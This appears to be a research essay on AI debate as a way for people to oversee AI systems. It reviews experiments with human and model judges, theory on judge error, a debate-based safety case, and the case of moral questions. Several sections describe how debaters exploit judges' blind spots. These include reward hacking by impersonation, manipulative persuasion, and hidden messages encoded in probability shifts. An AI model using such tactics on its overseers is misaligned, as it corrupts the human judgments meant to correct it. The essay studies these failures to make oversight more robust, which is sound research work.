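The experiment is a weaker test of entrenched beliefs than its design suggests. The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before hearing any arguments, so their general outlook can't have decided most of their answers. A person who strongly favours masks might also be tempted to reject one of the true claims, that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. A third of the judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one after a debate.

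### Unfamiliar technology

Carro and her co-authors asked 507 people to judge questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One question was whether US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words.

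Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone. With a single advisor, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is significant (p = 0.028), but it is based on only 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it.

That group may also have started low by chance, since every other group began at between 50% and 52%, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Two more groups read a debate about the same claim before discussing it with others. If we include them, with group sizes inferred from the percentages, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% among 324 people. This gain is smaller but probably a better estimate.

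The evidence that debate beats consultancy is less firm. After the arguments, debate judges were 8.9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, but with groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. A significant gain in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. When judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one, 58.4% got it right, also not clearly better than guessing.

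Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the advisor is wrong half the time. People normally use AI systems that are right more often than that, and the simplest strategy is to believe them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with simply believing the AI. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could consult an older language model about hard two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73%.

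The arguments may have helped a little, but people still did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer. These debates had only one turn, so the debaters never replied to each other. In the researchers' main experiment, which didn't use debate, people became more confident in a model's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong. Debate would be more useful if it could help people recognize when a usually reliable model is wrong.

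### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people. By majority vote, groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, they went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method. Discussion didn't help people who had read the debate, who were right 63.0% of the time before they talked it over and 62.2% afterwards.

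Voting exaggerates whichever way individuals lean. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least two are right is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

In the groups used for the votes, individuals were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. By the formula, a majority vote of three should be right 46% of the time before and 66% after, which is close to what happened. Voting therefore had the largest gain partly because it lowered the starting accuracy. Voting would also magnify the effect of a successful manipulation. If a debater reduced each judge's accuracy to 40%, a panel of three would be right only 35% of the time.

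The formula also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. *SLMJury* gives a rule for how much a panel steadies the verdict, which depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors. With *K* judges, the random variation in the panel's error, as a share of one judge's, is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) / *K*

Averaging the scores of seven judges would reduce the variance of their errors to 14% of a single judge's if the errors were independent, but only to 57% if they had a correlation of 0.5. When *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three language models, the best panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single model, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. Human judges in a debate all read the same arguments, so a technique that works on most people would lead them to make the same mistakes too. A panel protects better against an argument that exploits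 one person's peculiarities.

Carro and her co-authors found that replacing people with language models can make the problem worse. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a copy that was alone in being right gave up its answer more often (25.8%) than a copy that was alone in being wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, a model that was alone in being wrong gave up its answer more often.

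### How debate can help and still be exploitable

These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Rahman's and Carro's teams compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu's team compared two versions of a debate and didn't measure what people would have thought without one. Suppose judges side with the truth 60% of the time in plain debates, and a technique makes them 9 points more likely to side with whoever uses it. Accuracy would fall to 51% when the false side uses it and rise to 69% when the truthful side does. If each side uses it equally often, average accuracy stays at 60%, and debate still looks helpful.

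The effect on training could be different, because both debaters would learn a technique that wins votes. If it worked equally well for both, the effects might cancel out, which could be why more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. A technique that mainly helps the false side would be more dangerous. Inventing evidence is one example, because the truthful side often has real evidence to cite, but Liu's debaters weren't allowed to invent any.

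The tasks also gave the truthful side different advantages. A debater who knows that supersonic airliners carried passengers can settle the question by telling the judge. In the detective stories, both debaters worked from the same evidence, and the researchers had deliberately chosen an innocent suspect who looked guilty. Debate should help more when one side can produce a decisive fact than when both can offer a plausible reading of the same facts.

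All three teams gave instructions to existing models instead of training debaters against human judges, so the debaters could not learn what sways people most. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did train debaters, but with a language model as the judge. When the debater had no opponent, it learned tricks such as impersonation and adding comments like "The judge is convinced". Letting the debater answer its critic made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as a stronger judge that saw only the argument and the criticism. This suggests that an extra turn can make up for some of a judge's weakness, though Carro's experiments had mixed results for weaker model judges. Nobody knows whether an extra turn would do the same for a person judging a debater trained on human verdicts.

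### Debates without a correct answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral questions, but the judge was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four stronger models each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the researchers measured how often each debater won, not how often the judge was right.

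Debaters won more often when they argued for the view they had given earlier. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views, since language models learn from much the same text and often agree. A debater arguing for its own view would then usually be arguing for the judge's view too. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. This result fits the shared-views explanation better than the idea that the models argued badly when they were insincere.

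The judge mostly chose the same answer to a question regardless of which debater argued for it. In debates where both sides spoke at once, its verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time. If that figure is the share of the 24 verdicts that went to the more popular answer, random verdicts would give about 58%. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a large role. They also point out that some positions are easier to defend, so the judge may have been responding to better arguments. We can't look up the answers to these questions as we could for factual ones, so we can't tell whether the judge was resisting manipulation or ignoring good arguments.

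When the debaters took turns, however, the model judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models, whereas Liu's human judges sided more often with the first. Speaking order shouldn't decide a moral question, so the model judge fails the consistency test from Nora's case. It also can't stand in for human judges, since a debater that learned to exploit its preference for the last word might gain no advantage with people.

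Other work on moral debate has the same gap. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three language models debated each other on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. Such experiments can show how models influence one another, but not whether a debate would help a person judge well.

Researchers can score accuracy only on questions whose answers someone already knows, so they gave the human judges questions about masks, aircraft and fictional crimes. The results may not carry over to questions of value, because much of what helped the judges seems to have been evidence. In the COVID-19 debates, the AI systems most often presented conflicting evidence, and the best detectives were those who looked at physical clues. Nora and the program agree on who is on the ventilator, who is waiting for it and what their chances are. An opponent could object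 to the phrase "the current occupant" and remind her that the first patient has a name too, but no document would settle whether the hospital may take the machine away. None of these experiments shows whether hearing both sides would bring her verdict closer to her own considered standards.

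## What the theory of debate assumes about its judges

Computer scientists have also proved how large a question two AI systems could settle by debating in front of a judge, assuming the judge can answer small questions correctly. The proofs don't show that real judges meet this assumption, and judges may not meet it on moral questions.

### Replacing one large question with small ones

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a million numbers. Alice, one of the AI systems, says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are below 500,000. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way. After 20 halvings only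 one number is left, and the judge checks it and finds that Alice's claim about it is false. If Alice had given the true total, 78,498, Bob would have had no error to point to.

The general theorem concerns a judge who can do only short calculations, meaning ones whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With a single adviser, this judge can settle any question whose answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question that a computer could settle using memory that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe.

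Debate achieves this because Alice wins only if she has an opening statement that leaves her a good next statement whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Whether she can do this depends on a vast number of possible debates, but perfect players need to play out only one. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching one game and counting the score.

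Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, since no real system will play perfectly. The theorem also depends on the judge's final answer. Irving has since described debate as a faster way to run a huge computation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, that computation would give bad answers, and debate would reproduce them even if it worked perfectly.

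A debate about the ventilator rule would also end in small questions, and one might be whether leaving the machine where it is needs as much justification as moving it. The judge can check whether a number is prime, but the theorem gives no reason to think that Nora, or anyone else, would answer the ventilator question correctly.

### Arguments that depend on too many steps

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a debater can build a long false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The original theorem ignores this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by restricting the kinds of argument that Alice may use.

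In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she has miscounted at least 17. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper would overturn her argument, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she then loses.

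This rule would also stop the chain of twenty plausible steps from leading Nora to a conclusion she finds appalling. The argument works only if every step is true, so Bob might have only a one-in-20 chance of finding the flaw. Under this rule, Alice would lose just for offering the chain.

The judge's role hasn't changed, however, and a person still answers the final question. Li and colleagues treat that person as a black box that debaters can query but not inspect, as they say all earlier theory did. They define the correct answer to a final question as whatever the person answers. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better on this class of problems without relaxing the black-box assumption.

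This definition matters when the judge makes mistakes. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he catches a lie in at least 1 in 64 debates. To catch it with 99% probability, the AI systems may have to repeat the debate about 290 times, which is still far fewer than checking all 970,299 final questions (99 × 99 × 99). But suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of final questions and Alice always tells the truth. If the errors are independent, she has a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 290 debates. She can avoid this only by predicting the judge's answers and giving those instead of the true ones.

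### A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to allow for such mistakes. He models the judge as a "human oracle", a function that answers small questions and may give different answers to the same question on different occasions. He assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

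Take an ε of 1%. If someone draws ten questions at random and the errors are independent, the chance that the judge gets all ten right is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

But debaters don't draw questions at random. If there are 10,000 possible questions, the judge is wrong on 100 of them. A debater who knew which ones could make sure all ten came from those 100. Even a debater with much less control could often exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose Alice can take an argument in 100 directions, each ending in a random question, and can predict how the judge will answer. The chance that at least one direction ends in a mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

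Irving and colleagues saw a version of this in a small 2018 experiment. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture, taking turns to reveal one pixel each to a judge. The judge, a neural network, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Its errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely, but the successful lies in debates were concentrated on 8s and 9s. For instance, it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters found these weak spots by searching, without being told where they were.

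Irving's proposed remedy lets one debater override some of the judge's answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers to any of the small questions, up to a fraction ε of them, with whatever he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any set of answers that small, so it would survive the judge's real mistakes wherever they are. To keep Bob within this limit, the protocol freezes a copy of him near the start and tests how often it replaces the judge's answers to random questions.

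Irving's protocol may be too strict, because it could reject nearly all conclusions, true or false. Wei Dai, who raised the original worry about human values, replied that the answers relevant to any one statement may be a tiny part of the total. If there are 10,000 possible questions, Bob is allowed to rewrite 100 answers. That would cover all 99 papers in the earlier example, so Alice would lose however good her case was. A moral argument that depends on two or three small questions would be even easier to block.

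### One per cent of which questions?

The meaning of the 1% error rate depends on which questions it covers. These could be the questions people normally face, which Irving calls a natural distribution, or the questions that debates end on once the debaters have learned to play well. If the debaters have learned to end every debate on a strange question, a judge might be wrong on 1% of the first kind and nearly all of the second.

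Developers can at least observe the questions that debates end in, because trained debaters produce them. But an error rate measured on those questions would hold only while the debaters kept behaving the same way, since further training could change the questions and raise the error rate. Irving presents the choice between the two distributions as unsolved, and says that the error limit remains an assumption either way.

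Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Questions like Nora's have no answer key. Even with one, a judge would have to answer about 300 random questions without a mistake before we could be 95% confident that their error rate was below 1%.

Irving replied that, in some cases, researchers could have a larger team of experts spend longer on a question and count how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. He said they could also raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly, although he admitted that this "isn't amazing".

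The expert team would be a practical version of the reflection standard for Nora's verdict, with the same weakness. Suppose the team disagrees with the judge on 30 of 1,000 moral questions. If the team is right each time, the judge made at least 30 mistakes. But there could be another 50 questions on which both make the same mistake, and this method would not find them. The other reply sets ε by how cautious the developer can be, which doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

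A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that a single error rate doesn't show why people make mistakes. Tiredness may cause fairly random mistakes, but manipulation causes predictable mistakes in one direction. The judge's answer may also depend on how a question is worded and what came before it, as in the disease problem. Each wording then counts as a separate question, which gives debaters many more questions to choose from.

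### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research for its developer in a sealed data centre. It treats human error as one of the hardest parts of the case.

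The developer would first use debate to keep the agent's error rate low, and then argue that a low rate is good enough. For example, if the agent takes 500 actions and at most 1% are bad, it takes at most five bad actions, which is too few for sabotage that needs 50. This argument works for research in which single mistakes do little damage, but not for Nora's committee, where one wrong verdict could change the rule.

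Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to cancel out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. They suggest measuring these in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with the correct answers. Elsewhere, they could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues note that results from mathematics may not carry over, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it is unclear how low an error rate would be low enough.

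They also exclude questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias in AI research. This is a sensible way to make the problem easier, but it means the most detailed plan for relying on debate does not cover moral questions.

If someone extended the plan to such questions, a model that imitates human judges would decide the debates, so training would search for weaknesses in that model, and people might share some of them. A word could also change meaning from one small question to another. "Killing" might mean causing a death in one and wrongfully causing a death in another. A judge who sees only one of these questions wouldn't notice the change, although some versions of debate penalise such inconsistencies.

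### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

Even if the judge gives the right verdict and nobody lies, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, and she could prove it in several ways. She also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she picks the evidence that hints at neglect. She rightly wins, and her opponent, Bob, gains nothing by objecting to the hint because it makes no difference to the verdict.

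Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step of a long computation. She encodes the hidden message by shifting each report slightly up or down. Small shifts hardly affect her chance of winning, but the information they carry adds up over the rounds.

The shifts in the proof are extremely small. Alice is certain to get away with a shift only up to some limit, which is at most 1/2,400. If each step is really a fifty-fifty event and she shifts its probability by 1/2,400, a reader who knew what to look for could guess a yes-or-no message correctly 50.3% of the time after 100 rounds and about 80% of the time after a million. The theorem is therefore little threat to a debate of three or four turns. The bridge example is more worrying for human judges, because a debater who chooses between true arguments can convey far more in one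 sentence than a shift of 1/2,400 does.

The researchers partly fix this by letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's reports over many rounds, which reveals a steady bias that no single report would. With this rule, an unbiased Alice wins at least three times in five, while an Alice whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins at most once in 150. But the check compares her reports with the probabilities they should have matched. To check moral arguments this way, we would need to know what a neutral selection of true considerations looks like. If Alice wins 50 debates about individual patients and always argues from their odds of survival, the judge may start to think that those odds are what matters. Someone could notice the pattern but might not be able to say how often an unbiased debater would have mentioned the odds.

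Buhl and colleagues share this concern. They note that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

### If judges can be exploited

If skilled argument can lead judges to almost any moral verdict, training would reward whichever debater exploits them best, unless the opponent can expose the trick in terms the judges accept.

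The more powerful a trick is, the more often opponents must expose it to remove the incentive to use it. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched, so each wins half the time, and a debater whose trick is exposed always loses. The techniques in the detective-story experiment shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, which would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. If the opponent successfully exposes such a technique more than about 15% of the time, a debater is more likely to win without it. For a trick that wins 95% of debates when nobody exposes it, the threshold is 47%.

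This may be hard to achieve for moral arguments. Bob can expose a false quotation by showing the source, but if Alice has made Nora feel that only the numbers matter, he has to convince Nora that the feeling is a mistake. A judge who is quick to punish manipulation also gives both sides a reason to accuse honest opponents of it. Irving and colleagues suggest having one model play both sides to keep the debaters evenly matched, but Bob may then overlook the same flaws as Alice. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' errors more alike than different people's.

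Length limits fit this case best. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to take over someone's mind, so short statements would give the opponent a chance to intervene before an attack succeeds. The best evidence for these limits comes from the political trials, where an AI lost its advantage over expert debaters when it had to match their length and speed. It was still as persuasive as they were, so such limits would weaken persuasion without removing it. They could also prevent an honest debater from explaining a complicated point.

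Delaying the verdict would help if the effects of tricks fade faster than the effects of good reasons. Most of the change in people's policy attitudes disappeared within months, but nobody has shown that the part caused by tricks disappears first. A judge who waits a week may have forgotten both arguments. Waiting would also slow training, which needs many verdicts.

Adding judges is the weakest remedy, because voting makes a trick that works on most people even more likely to succeed. Asking judges for their opinion after every statement would be more useful. Irving and colleagues propose this as a test of whether a debate has settled. If each new statement still reverses the judge's view at the end, the verdict depends on who spoke last.

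### If convictions hold

Now suppose that no argument can move people from their deepest moral views. Debaters then couldn't argue a judge into new values, but they couldn't correct the judge either. If judges start out right on 70% of moral questions and never change their minds, their verdicts will be right 70% of the time, however much the AI systems know. Training would teach the debaters to find out what the judge believes and defend it. If AI systems had been trained in 1800 to debate slavery before a jury of slaveholders, they would probably have become very good at defending it.

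Irving and colleagues themselves ask whether any reply could succeed if one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and whether people could be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". Psychologists use the term belief bias for judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by its logic. Their 2018 paper suggests choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then testing whether two or three steps of debate reduce the bias.

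Short statements would do little to help a judge like this, and might make things worse by leaving no room for an unfamiliar argument. Some indirect evidence suggests that a delay would help. Two studies that Irving and colleagues cite found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not. A 15-second wait didn't reduce the order effect among professional philosophers, so a useful delay would probably need to be longer. People can also use the extra time to find reasons to keep their old view.

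Choosing or instructing judges differently may help. In one study, measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was less prone to belief bias. In another, people did better on science tests when the instructions asked what is known rather than what they believe. Neither study tested moral verdicts, and selecting judges for open-mindedness might also select people who are easier to exploit.

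Using several judges can help if their convictions differ. Judges who share a mistake will repeat it in their vote. But if the judges split according to the views they held before the debate, the developer learns that the debate isn't resolving the question and can choose not to use the verdict as a reward.

### Firm on some questions and movable on others

The evidence on moral conviction and framing best fits a mixture of these cases. People resist persuasion somewhat more when they see a view as moral, but they can be quite easy to persuade on questions they have hardly thought about. Nora may be firm that the hospital must not take a ventilator from a patient who needs it, yet have no settled view on whether a patient "needs" a machine that raises the chance of survival from 2% to 3%.

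A mixed judge can look reliable in tests and still be easy to exploit. Suppose that 95% of the possible small questions are familiar and Nora is wrong on 1% of those, while the other 5% are unfamiliar and she is wrong on 40% of them. Her overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 3%

If debaters learn to end every debate on an unfamiliar question, the rate rises to 40%, and higher if they can choose which one. They only have to persuade the judge that this case falls outside her conviction about taking ventilators away, without challenging the conviction itself.

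The best remedy is to identify the unfamiliar questions and keep them out of debate. Irving and colleagues note that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge with confidence. They would also reward a debater for admitting that a question can't be settled, if it can defend that claim against its opponent. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which they think people are biased. None of these proposals has been tested on moral questions, and debaters could misuse the last one by blocking any question on which they expected to lose.

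To help find the questions to exclude, developers could put each final question to several people in several wordings and discard the verdict if the answers disagree. People who have no settled view are likely to give answers that differ from one another and change with the wording. This check would miss any question on which a debater had misled everyone in the same direction, so it is better at detecting confused judges than manipulated ones. Length limits and delays would still be worth using on the unfamiliar questions that remain, for the same reasons as with exploitable judges.

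Value questions are also hard to keep out of debate because many look factual. Whether a bridge is unsafe depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and whether a research plan is good enough depends on what would be lost if it failed. Even if a developer could remove every such question, someone would still have to answer the important ones. Nora's committee would have to decide about the ventilator without AI debate, and its members might ask a single chat program for advice instead.
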